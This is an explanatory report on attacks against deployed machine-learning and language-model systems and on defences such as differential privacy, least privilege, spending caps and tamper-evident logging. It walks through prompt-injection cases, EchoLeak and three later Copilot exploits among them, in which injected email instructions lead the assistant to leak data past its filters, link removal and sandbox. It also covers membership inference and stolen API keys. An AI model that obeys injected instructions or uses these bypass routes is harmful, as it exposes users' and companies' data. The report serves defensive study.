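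Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this idea against MemGuard, a defence that distorts confidence scores but never changes the predicted label. The table shows each attack's accuracy at determining whether a record was in the training set. Half the records were, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Training data | Attack using confidence, no defence | Same attack against MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
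|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

MemGuard made the first attack no more accurate than guessing but had no effect on the second, because it doesn't change the labels. Any defence that changes only the scores has this weakness. The models in these tests were trained on 10,000 records or fewer and were badly overfitted. The attacks became less accurate as the training sets grew, so they would probably be less accurate against a fraud model trained on millions of payments.

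Hiding the scores still forces an attacker to send more queries. The label-only attack in the table used 10,000 queries per record. A related attack on images needed about 2,500, which cost around 25 cents per record. Throttling can slow such a series of queries, and similarity detectors can look for it.

### Membership inference with a single query

An attacker with data similar to a model's training data can use a single query to test whether a particular record was in the training set. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, which needs only the label the model returns. The attacker first trains several models on the similar data, then uses them to alter the record just enough that a model that had never seen it would probably misclassify it. If the target model still gives the right label, the record was probably in its training set.

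When the attack identified a record in one collection of small images as training data, it was right 96.2 per cent of the time, but it found only 5 per cent of the training records. Earlier label-only attacks used up to about 6,000 queries, and the best of them was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

How often the attack is right depends on what share of the candidates were in the training set. On a second image collection, it identified 18.9 per cent of the training records and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set. At those rates, the attack would find about 19 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only 16 per cent of its flags would be correct. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person was in the training set.

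As with a transfer attack, there is no series of queries for throttling to slow or monitoring to detect. Both help only if the attacker works through a long list of people. OWASP suggests treating unusually high confidence as a weak sign of membership inference, but here the attacker deliberately lowers the model's confidence in the record, so that sign may be missing. Access control helps by reducing the number of people who can query the model.

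The bank's customers already see only "approved" or "declined", so the bank has no score left to hide. An outsider would need payment data much like the bank's to train the other models, and would have to submit a payment closely resembling someone else's. Those obstacles probably protect the bank more than a query limit would.

### Removing data and duplicates before training

Controls on the training data can protect against both attacks, however many queries an attacker sends. The simplest is to leave sensitive data out. If the bank replaces every account number with a placeholder before fine-tuning, the assistant can't memorise the numbers. Deleting them from the bank's files after fine-tuning may still leave them in the weights, and the reliable remedy is then to train again on the cleaned data.

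It is hard to find everything that should be removed from free text. When Nasr and colleagues searched model replies for personal information, they used fixed patterns for phone numbers and addresses, but also needed a language model to catch unusual formats, such as an email address with "AT" and "DOT" spelled out. A bank that relied on patterns alone would fail to remove some of these.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of text. Earlier research summarised by Liu and colleagues found that models memorise more when the training data contains more duplicates. A customer's letter that the bank had stored in 50 places would therefore be at greater risk than one stored once.

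Deduplicating training data doesn't always reduce total leakage. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, an open research model, trained with and without deduplication. From a billion tokens of output, they extracted 1,281,172 different memorised sequences from the larger ordinary model and 1,313,758 from its deduplicated counterpart. The smaller pair also showed a slight increase. The totals don't count the duplicated texts separately, and those may well have leaked less often, but a deduplicated model can still memorise a great deal.

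Exact deduplication misses near copies. It treats twelve monthly statements with different dates as different documents, even though they all contain the same name and account number.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

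Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

For membership inference, let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training set". Suppose the attacker says this 1 per cent of the time when the record was absent. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the attacker can say it at most 2.7 per cent of the time when the record was present, because e¹ is about 2.7. With ε = 3, the limit rises to 20 per cent, and with ε = 5, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The single-query attack achieved 18.9 per cent at the same 1 per cent error rate, so a guarantee with ε below about 2.9 would have ruled that result out.

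The limit holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how many queries they send, which throttling can't guarantee. But it applies to each record separately. For a customer with k records, the guarantee weakens to kε, so 50 payments with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 5. The bank would have to decide whether the guarantee should apply to each payment or to each customer. Duplicate records weaken it in the same way, which is another reason to remove them.

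Developers usually train such models by capping each record's effect on every update to the weights and then adding random noise. The noise also hides some of the pattern the model is supposed to learn. In their experiments on small images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of an undefended model only with ε above 100. Since e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits, that guarantee is practically meaningless. Stronger settings reduced membership inference but also greatly reduced accuracy.

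The downside was much smaller when the group started from a model trained on non-private data and used differential privacy only for the final training on private data. A bank could do this by starting from a public language model. The privacy guarantee would then cover its customers' conversations but not the public text from the earlier training.

### When one defence weakens another

The bank may also consider adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist misleading inputs. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences of this general kind and found that all six made membership inference easier. Compared with an ordinary model, the attacker's advantage (twice the improvement over guessing) was up to 4.5 times as large on images of faces, 3.5 times on small photographs of objects and twice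 on pictures of clothing.

These defences teach the model to give the same answer throughout a small area around each training example. Each example therefore has more influence on the model, and the resistance doesn't carry over fully to new inputs. Even a crude attack can exploit the difference by guessing that a record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of training and other records, the share of correct guesses is

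1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

Song and colleagues examined an ordinary model that correctly classified 100 per cent of its training images and 95 per cent of new ones. An attacker who guesses that correctly classified images were in the training set and misclassified ones were not would be right 52.5 per cent of the time, given equal numbers of training and new images. An adversarially trained model scored 99 and 87 per cent, which raises the attacker's accuracy to 56 per cent.

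Adversarial training does not help every attack. Peng and colleagues found that it made their single-query attack somewhat less effective, though not enough to be a reliable defense. Their attack depends on altered inputs, which adversarial training trains the model to resist whether or not the original record was in the training set.

A routine way of reducing overfitting can make some attacks stronger. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an image model on slightly shifted copies of each picture, which raised its accuracy on new images from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent. As expected, this weakened attacks based on the model's confidence. But it strengthened an attack that queried the model with similarly shifted copies, because the model had learned those too.

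Most research on such conflicts has tested defences two at a time. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software to test larger combinations. They surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working in their system and ran about 700 combinations. The results depended on the lifecycle stage at which each defence acted and on the order of defences within a stage.

Some research tools could not be combined. For example, a tool that reports only a final score produces nothing the next tool can use as input. With 11 working tools, there are 55 possible pairs and 2,048 possible selections of any size, ignoring order. A team can't test them all for every model, so it has to choose the few combinations it might deploy. If the bank added adversarial training to its fraud model, it would need to check whether the new version was harder to fool and also repeat its membership inference tests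 on it.

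## Instructions hidden in documents that an assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page or a customer's letter that the model reads for somebody else, so a control on users can miss the attacker. Evasion searches, distillation and data extraction instead depend on queries that the attacker sends, as does direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the chat.

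### EchoLeak

When an employee asks a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searches that person's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email them, and the search may put an outsider's email in the same prompt as the company's confidential documents.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing instructions to an employee who uses Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieves the attacker's email. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information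 in its prompt and puts it in the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because nobody has to click on anything.

Microsoft had safeguards along most of this path, but the researchers got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
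| Input classifier | Keep injected instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link removal | Delete outside links from replies | It missed less common ways of writing a link |
| List of permitted addresses | Stop the browser loading images from unknown sites | A permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside pages on request |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The instructions included one not to mention the email |

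The attacker did not need permission to read the confidential files because Copilot already had it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few permissions that gets a more privileged program to act for it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Customers didn't have to install anything, but as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting could have protected them before the fix. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

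### Three more ways out in 2026

The fix closed the routes that Aim Labs had found, but Copilot still couldn't reliably tell instructions from content. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three start with an email that the victim never opens (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*), but they send the data out in different ways.

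One attack again used an image's address to send out data, this time through Microsoft's Bing service. Another made Copilot save an Office document or PDF with data embedded in a link, and the data left the company when Microsoft's background processing handled the file. The third used Copilot to run Python code. The code should have run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, but the researchers bypassed the restrictions and sent data directly to an outside server.

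Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, so the last fix came at least 87 days after the report. Cato knows of no affected customers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a related Copilot flaw that required the user to click a link.

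Creating files and running code are useful features, but each gave the data a new way to leak. A company that extends its own assistant should therefore test whether each new ability can leak data, even if the ability has nothing to do with sending messages.

### Query limits, logins and logs

EchoLeak needed only one question from an employee and one reply from Copilot, so a limit of one query per hour wouldn't have stopped it. The attacker could also improve the odds without extra queries. The researchers did this by writing one long email that covered many office topics, so that a search on any of them might retrieve it. Since this took only one email, a cap on the number of emails from each sender wouldn't have helped either.

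Access control had a small effect. It kept the attacker from querying Copilot directly, so the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask something and couldn't read the reply. But the employee had logged in properly and was entitled to see the files. OWASP makes the same point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It says authentication "confirms identity, not intent", so an agent acting on injected instructions still passes the check.

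Logging would not have stopped the leak, because the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the reply, sending the data out before an analyst can read the log entry. The employee would have seen at most a broken image and had little reason to report it. Because a Microsoft service forwarded the request, the company's network records might have shown only a connection to a Microsoft address. Logs can still help investigators work out whose data left if they record which documents the assistant read.

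Monitoring can prevent such a leak only if it checks the reply before the browser displays it, or blocks the outgoing request. OWASP also suggests alerts when an assistant performs a sensitive operation after reading outside content. These alerts would suit an assistant that rarely reads such content, but they would go off for almost every task if the assistant handles customers' letters all day.

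### How much input filters help

A filter that recognises injected instructions could stop the attack at the start. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested a browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without Anthropic's safety measures and 11.2 per cent with them. Those measures included more than a filter, so a filter alone would probably have achieved less. At 11.2 per cent, someone who attacks 50 users once each can expect five or six successes.

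Results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including input filters. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who can study it, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

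Ravia attributes part of the weakness to a lack of good training data, since injected instructions can appear in any language, tone or subject. Ordinary emails also often contain instructions, such as a request to send the sales figures by Friday. If a company receives 40,000 outside emails a day, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would withhold about 200 legitimate ones from the assistant, and a stricter setting would withhold more. A filter is still worth having because it stops careless attacks and makes careful ones harder, but the company has to plan for the malicious emails that get through.

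### When the user is the attacker

A user who injects instructions directly sees every reply, so a failed attempt helps with the next one. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) shows how much repetition can matter. On a set of strong prompt injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, 100 of them would have succeeded almost every time:

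1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The measured figure is much lower, which suggests that some of the targets resist nearly everything while others give way quickly.

Throttling can slow repeated attempts here, but an ordinary limit may not be enough. At one query per minute, an attacker can still make 100 attempts in an hour and 40 minutes.

Limiting detected attempts works better. If the bank suspended an account after ten of them, an attacker facing the odds in Anthropic's test would have about a one in three chance of success, compared with nearly two in three with 100 attempts. This assumes that the bank recognises the failed attempts and that the attacker can't open another account. The bank's identity checks help stop attackers from opening new accounts.

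An outsider can also repeat an indirect attack by sending more emails. Those emails don't count toward query limits, but when an attempt fails, the outsider may learn only that no data arrived.

### The three conditions for leakage

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's article of the same name, identifies three conditions that together allow this kind of theft. The system can read private data, takes in text that an attacker controls, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

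Removing any one of them prevents the theft, however persuasive the injected text is. But an assistant with no outgoing channel could still delete files or give its user a false summary.

One of the conditions, an outgoing channel, is easy to overlook. Copilot could send data out by displaying an image, even though it couldn't send emails on its own. To remove the outgoing channel, a company has to control everything that can carry data out, including links, images, generated files and the network connection of any code the assistant runs.

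The attacker's text is harder to remove, since the assistant often has to read outside documents to do its task. Developers can put tags around text from these documents and tell the model not to follow any instructions between the tags. The model may still follow them, so this only lowers the attack's success rate.

A stricter method leaves the decision to the search software. Reddy and Gujral suggest answering from internal sources by default and using outside messages only when the user asks for them, without mixing the two. This makes it harder to answer a question like "Does the supplier's new delivery date fit our launch plan?" The supplier's email comes from outside and the plan is internal, so the employee would have to ask two questions and compare the answers.

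Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown outsiders never contribute to answers about internal projects. Yet their table of defences lists this measure as failing against zero-click theft. They may have been allowing for users who choose to include outside mail, but the table's ratings are theoretical because they ran no experiments. The argument in the text is more convincing, since an email that never enters the prompt can't influence the reply.

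### Least privilege outside the model

The remaining condition is access to private data. Most assistants need some to be useful, but most could do their work with less. Copilot, for example, could search everything its user was allowed to read. An employee may need all of that over a year, but answering one question usually requires very little of it.

Limits on which records an assistant can open have to be enforced by software outside the model, such as the database's access controls, which injected instructions can't override. A system prompt that forbids the assistant to open salary records is only more text in the model's input, so a document containing injected instructions may lead the model to ignore it.

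OWASP recommends short-lived credentials limited to specific services and operations, with a fresh session for each task. An assistant that has prepared a payroll report then can't reopen the payroll data when it later reads a stranger's email. When one agent passes work to another, OWASP recommends that the request identify the person who started the task. Otherwise, a less privileged agent could get a more privileged one to fetch data that its user isn't allowed to see, much as the EchoLeak email did with Copilot.

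### Which permission the bank should remove

Suppose the bank gives its complaints team an assistant that handles 400 emailed complaints a day. It reads each complaint, looks up accounts in the customer database and emails a reply. All three conditions hold, so one malicious complaint could make the assistant look up another customer's account and email the details to the attacker. The bank can remove any of the three permissions.

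| Permission removed | What staff have to do instead | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading complaints | Write every reply themselves, at six minutes each | 40 hours |
| Looking up accounts | Find and add the account details, at three minutes each | 20 hours |
| Sending email | Check and send the assistant's drafts, at 40 seconds each | About 4.5 hours |

The permission to send email is the easiest for the bank to give up. Customers no longer get instant replies, so a message sent at midnight is answered the next morning. The bank also has to display the drafts as plain text, without images or working links, and deny the assistant access to the web. Otherwise, the data could leak before anyone presses "send".

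A hurried employee might still approve a draft that contains another customer's details, so the bank can also narrow the second permission. The database would release only the account of the customer whose complaint is open, and ordinary software would take the reply address from the bank's records. Even a successful injection could then send a customer's account details only to that customer's registered address.

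This reduces the assistant's usefulness a little further. A complaint about a payment that reached the wrong person involves two accounts, and staff would have to look up the second one themselves. Twenty such complaints a day, at three minutes each, would add an hour of work. The total would then be about five and a half hours a day, compared with 40 without the assistant.

### Human approval and caps on tool calls

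Some assistants need to be able to take irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting records. The software can hold each of these actions until a person approves it. EchoLeak involved no approval step, because loading an image didn't count as an action that needed consent.

Reddy and Gujral propose asking the user before the assistant contacts an outside address. In EchoLeak, the request went first to a Microsoft service, so a question that named only that service would have looked harmless. An approval screen should show the final destination and the exact data to be sent. The software that carries out the action should supply these details, because injected instructions could also alter a summary the model writes. People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about the few actions that could do serious damage.

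Caps on tool calls limit the damage when nobody is monitoring the agent. A tool call is a model's request for software to do something, such as search a database. OWASP recommends capping tool calls and outgoing connections for each session, with lower caps for agents that process untrusted content. When an agent reaches a hard limit, the software should end the session and raise an alert.

Suppose the complaints assistant normally makes four tool calls per complaint and the bank sets the cap at eight. If the database didn't restrict lookups to the open complaint, an injected instruction to collect 5,000 accounts one by one would get at most eight before the session ended. An attacker who sent 100 such complaints could still get 800, so the bank would also need a cap across all sessions. It would have to limit records per call too, since a single search could otherwise return all 5,000. But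 no workable cap would have stopped EchoLeak, which needed only one reply containing data that Copilot had already retrieved.

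## Stolen access keys and the uses and risks of usage logs

The sender of the EchoLeak email had to trick an assistant into using its permissions. A thief who copies the key the bank uses to call its model supplier can send queries directly, and the supplier bills the bank for them. Security researchers call this theft of paid model access LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, traces it to May 2024 and describes an underground market that has since grown around it.

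Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled this year. Muncaster (2026) quotes the main figures in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and totalled up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

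Thieves use stolen access themselves or resell it. One reseller shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Several victims had never activated the AI service they were billed for. The thieves had stolen a general cloud credential and turned the service on.

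### Why the supplier accepts a stolen key

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each query. The supplier's software finds the key's account, checks that the account may use the model, and charges it. This check shows that the sender has the key, but not how the sender got it. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) compares a key to a credit card number, since anyone who has it can spend on the account.

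Multifactor authentication makes an employee's login harder to steal, but a program that sends queries automatically can't confirm each one on a phone. A thief can also steal the token that proves a user has already logged in. David describes a group that ran a fake portal and tricked people into pasting such tokens into it.

A supplier can restrict a key to the customer's own network addresses. A stolen copy then won't work from any other address, but an intruder on the customer's server could still use the key from there.

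Many keys leak through carelessness. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which detected almost 23.8 million keys, passwords and other secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2024. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identifies 1,748 working keys for 14 services on public websites. Of these exposures, 84 per cent were in JavaScript, which every visitor's browser downloads.

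### Short-lived keys and narrow permissions

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 Docker images, which are packaged copies of software, and published the images on public registries. Markovic (2026), in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*, reports that in the first round, bots used every Amazon Web Services (AWS) key within 15 minutes. The median time was 51 seconds, so the owner of a real key could hardly have revoked it in time.

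If the keys had expired after an hour, the bots could still have used them, but not for long. Expiry would have worked better for the OpenAI keys, because bots tried them soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last publication, someone emptied the account in less than a day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves had resold the keys in the meantime.

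Expiry also helps when owners are slow to act. *Keys on Doormats* reports that only about half of the exposed credentials disappeared within two weeks after the researchers warned the people responsible.

Giving an access key a short lifetime achieves little if its holder can create new credentials. In Google's cases, thieves set up their own accounts and keys to keep their access. One thief repeatedly created and deleted accounts while watching the victim's costs rise on the billing page.

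Narrow permissions prevent this. The assistant's key needs permission to query one model, but not to create keys, activate other services or open the billing page. In the second Stony Brook round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used any tokens with them, apparently because the bots could detect which keys were worth using.

A key's permissions can also widen without anyone changing the key. Aviatrix, another security vendor, describes thousands of public Google Cloud keys that had served as harmless billing identifiers. When developers enabled the Gemini API on the same projects, the keys also gave access to Gemini. A key restricted to a list of named services would not have gained this access.

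### Spending caps and usage alerts

Suppose a thief copies the bank's key at six o'clock on Friday evening and spends at a rate of $100,000 a day. The bank revokes the key at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. Without a cap, the loss is $262,500. If the supplier enforces a cap of $500 per calendar day, the loss is at most

L = min(sD, nC) = min(262,500, 4 × 500) = $2,000,

where s is the thief's spending per day, D is the delay in days before the bank revokes the key, C is the daily cap, and n is the number of calendar days on which the thief can spend. Each further day of delay costs $500 instead of $100,000.

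The table compares the cap with other controls against the same thief.

| Control | Largest loss | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | $262,500 | The bank revokes the key after 63 hours |
| Usage alert | $20,833 | The alert takes four hours to arrive, and staff revoke the key an hour later |
| Permission to use only a cheaper model | $13,125 | The model costs a twentieth as much, and the thief uses as many tokens |
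| Key that expires after an hour | $4,167 | The thief can't renew it |
| Daily cap of $500 | $2,000 | The supplier enforces the cap immediately |

At this rate the thief would reach the $500 cap in about seven minutes, and the assistant would stop answering customers until midnight. The outage would at least reveal the theft on Friday evening. The bank can protect its other applications by giving each one its own key and cap.

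A budget setting may only send an alert when spending passes a threshold, without stopping queries. Even a limit that does stop queries can be raised. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes customers who say automated systems raised their limits to as much as $100,000 despite the caps they had set.

Spending caps matter to small customers too. In *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who normally spent about $3 a month reported a charge of $4,897 after someone sent about 1.65 million requests through one key in under two days. A firm cap of $10 a day would have limited the loss to at most $30, because a period that short can fall on no more than three calendar dates.

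The first sign of a stolen key costs too little to trigger a spending alert. One group in Google's report tested each stolen key by requesting a single token of output, and according to David, the victim's detection tools didn't detect the test. An alert for a key's first use from an unfamiliar network address would be more likely to catch it.

The bank can also plant decoy keys. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, left decoy AWS credentials on machines designed to attract intruders. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one within ten seconds on the cheapest text-generating model Amazon sells. Using a decoy sets off an alert, and false alarms should be rare because no legitimate program has a reason to use one. However, this method misses thieves who don't find a decoy.

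### Queries that consume too much computation

Capping the number of queries is a poor way to limit cost. The forum customer's requests cost about 0.3 cents each. The thief who emptied the Stony Brook account sent only 143 requests, about one every ten minutes, but they averaged about 126,000 tokens each.

In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike involving nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have cut that to about 120, but it would not have affected the thief who sent 143 large requests. Rate limits therefore have to cover tokens as well as requests.

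Customers with valid accounts can exploit the same gap. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone sends inputs designed to make the model do as much work as possible, either to run up the operator's bill or to slow the service for other users. A language model writes one token at a time, so a request for an enormous list takes much longer than a short question. A reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens about a puzzle before it answers. Long inputs also increase the work because, in the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the work. An attacker can also hide the puzzle in a document that an agent will read.

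Suppose the bank ran the assistant on its own server, which could handle eight queries at once. The server could answer 240 queries a minute if each took two seconds, but only eight if each took a minute. Eight accounts each sending one of these long queries a minute would stay within a strict per-user limit and still leave no capacity for anyone else.

A ten-second time limit would raise the number of queries needed to fill the server to 48 a minute, but it would also cut off some customers' longer answers. The bank can also cap the length of inputs, answers and hidden reasoning. These caps apply to every query, so an attacker can't avoid them by opening more accounts, but enough accounts could still fill the server.

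### What a useful log holds

To recognise either kind of abuse, staff need a log that records more than the number of queries. The table adapts OWASP's recommendations to the bank's complaints assistant.

| Log entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| User or program, key identifier, network address, session | Who sent the query, and has this key ever come from there before? |
| Time, processing time and token count | Is someone overloading the service or spending the bank's money? |
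| Model version, settings and system prompt version | Did the problem begin with an update? |
| Input and output | What did the attacker try, and what did the reply give away? |
| Filters triggered and action taken | Did a safeguard notice, and did it block anything? |

The log should identify each key by a label and never contain the key itself, or anyone who can read the log can steal the key.

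For agents, the log also has to cover each tool call, including which tool the agent used, with what arguments, on which records, and whether the software permitted or refused it. OWASP adds whose request the agent was carrying out and whether a person approved the step. Without that information, investigators who see that the assistant opened a stranger's account can't tell whether an employee asked for it or the assistant was following instructions injected through an email.

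If all the steps of a task share an identifier, investigators can put them in order, even when one agent passed work to another. OWASP also recommends recording what an agent writes to its long-term memory, since an instruction planted there may take effect weeks later.

Some agents also write out their plans and reasoning. A mismatch between the plan and the tool calls can be a warning. The tool calls are better evidence because, as OWASP points out, the written plans and reasoning are model output and may not reflect the actual computation.

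### Making changes to a log visible

An intruder may edit the log to hide the attack. Tamper-evident logging doesn't prevent this, but it lets investigators detect it. One common design works as follows:

1. The logging software writes record rᵢ, which contains the input, the output and details such as the model version.
2. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The calculation includes the previous record's hash: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).
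3. A separate service signs the hash with a private key that the logging server can't read.
4. An independent time-stamping authority adds the time and its own signature, so even the holder of the signing key can't backdate the record.
5. The software sends a copy to storage that neither the agent nor the server's administrators can change.
6. To check the log, an investigator recalculates every hash and compares it with the signed one.

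If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash in the chain. Deleting the last 100 records leaves a shorter but still valid chain, which is why the outside copies matter. The method can't show that a record was true when it was written. An intruder who takes over the logging software can write false records from then on, and the service will sign them.

OWASP explains that signing an AI model's answer alone isn't enough, because the model can give different answers to the same input. The signed record also has to tie the answer to the input, the model version and the settings.

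### From an alert to a response

OWASP advises planning a response for every kind of alert. The response can be doing nothing, automatic filtering, slowing or blocking, or an investigation by staff. The right choice depends on how certain the detection is and how much harm could follow.

Take the stolen key again. Suppose wrongly blocking it costs the bank $400 an hour, because staff have to answer customers themselves, while leaving it in a thief's hands costs $4,167 an hour. If p is the probability of theft, blocking is cheaper on average when

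p × 4,167 > (1 − p) × 400,

which is true once p exceeds about 9 per cent. The bank should therefore block the key on fairly weak evidence and ask questions afterwards. For a customer who has sent three very long questions, the potential loss is a few dollars and a mistaken block shuts out a real person, so slowing the account makes more sense.

A misbehaving agent can keep acting while staff discuss what to do. OWASP says staff must be able to stop it from outside the model, for example by revoking its credentials or isolating its session, so that containment doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Staff also need to suspend routine deletion of the relevant logs, or they may lose evidence during the investigation.

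### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, which would include the bank's loan-scoring model but probably not its fraud model.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
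| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

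Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems covered by the article, such as loan-scoring models, have to draw up their own lists.

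OWASP writes that Article 12 calls for records over multiple years, but the article sets no retention period. Article 18 of the Act sets a ten-year period for technical documentation.

The European Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk duties, including logging. They would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

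### Logs as a target

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found it could also run commands on it. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The database needed its own access control, because a login page on the chatbot could not have protected it.

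Logs hold secrets partly because users type them in. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examines 230,935 stored sessions with a security agent and shows users pasting lists of live keys into their prompts. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that 62 applications on model-sharing sites logged personal medical data and 138 captured credentials such as OpenAI keys. Someone who steals a log may therefore find keys they can use to steal more. Software can remove strings in known key formats before it writes a record, but it won't recognise every password.

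The bank's suppliers may keep logs too. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested this for the security company Dragos by putting decoy secrets in two million prompts. The test revealed breaches at three providers. It also showed that some providers ignored zero data retention settings, which should prevent them from storing prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it identified the source of the leak. The three providers hadn't known about their breaches. An attempt to use a decoy is strong evidence of a leak, although Dragos sells security products and has an interest in such findings.

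### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can also force a company to keep logs longer than it planned. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but the order required it to keep those chats indefinitely. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or business customers whose agreements provided for zero data retention.

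OpenAI challenged the order and lost. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. The logs already saved remained available for the lawsuit. In a related dispute, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Because a court can suspend deletion, a promise to delete data after 30 days protects users less than not storing it.

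### How long to keep logs

If the bank's assistant handles 200,000 queries a day, a breach would expose six million queries from a 30-day log and about 36 million from a six-month log.

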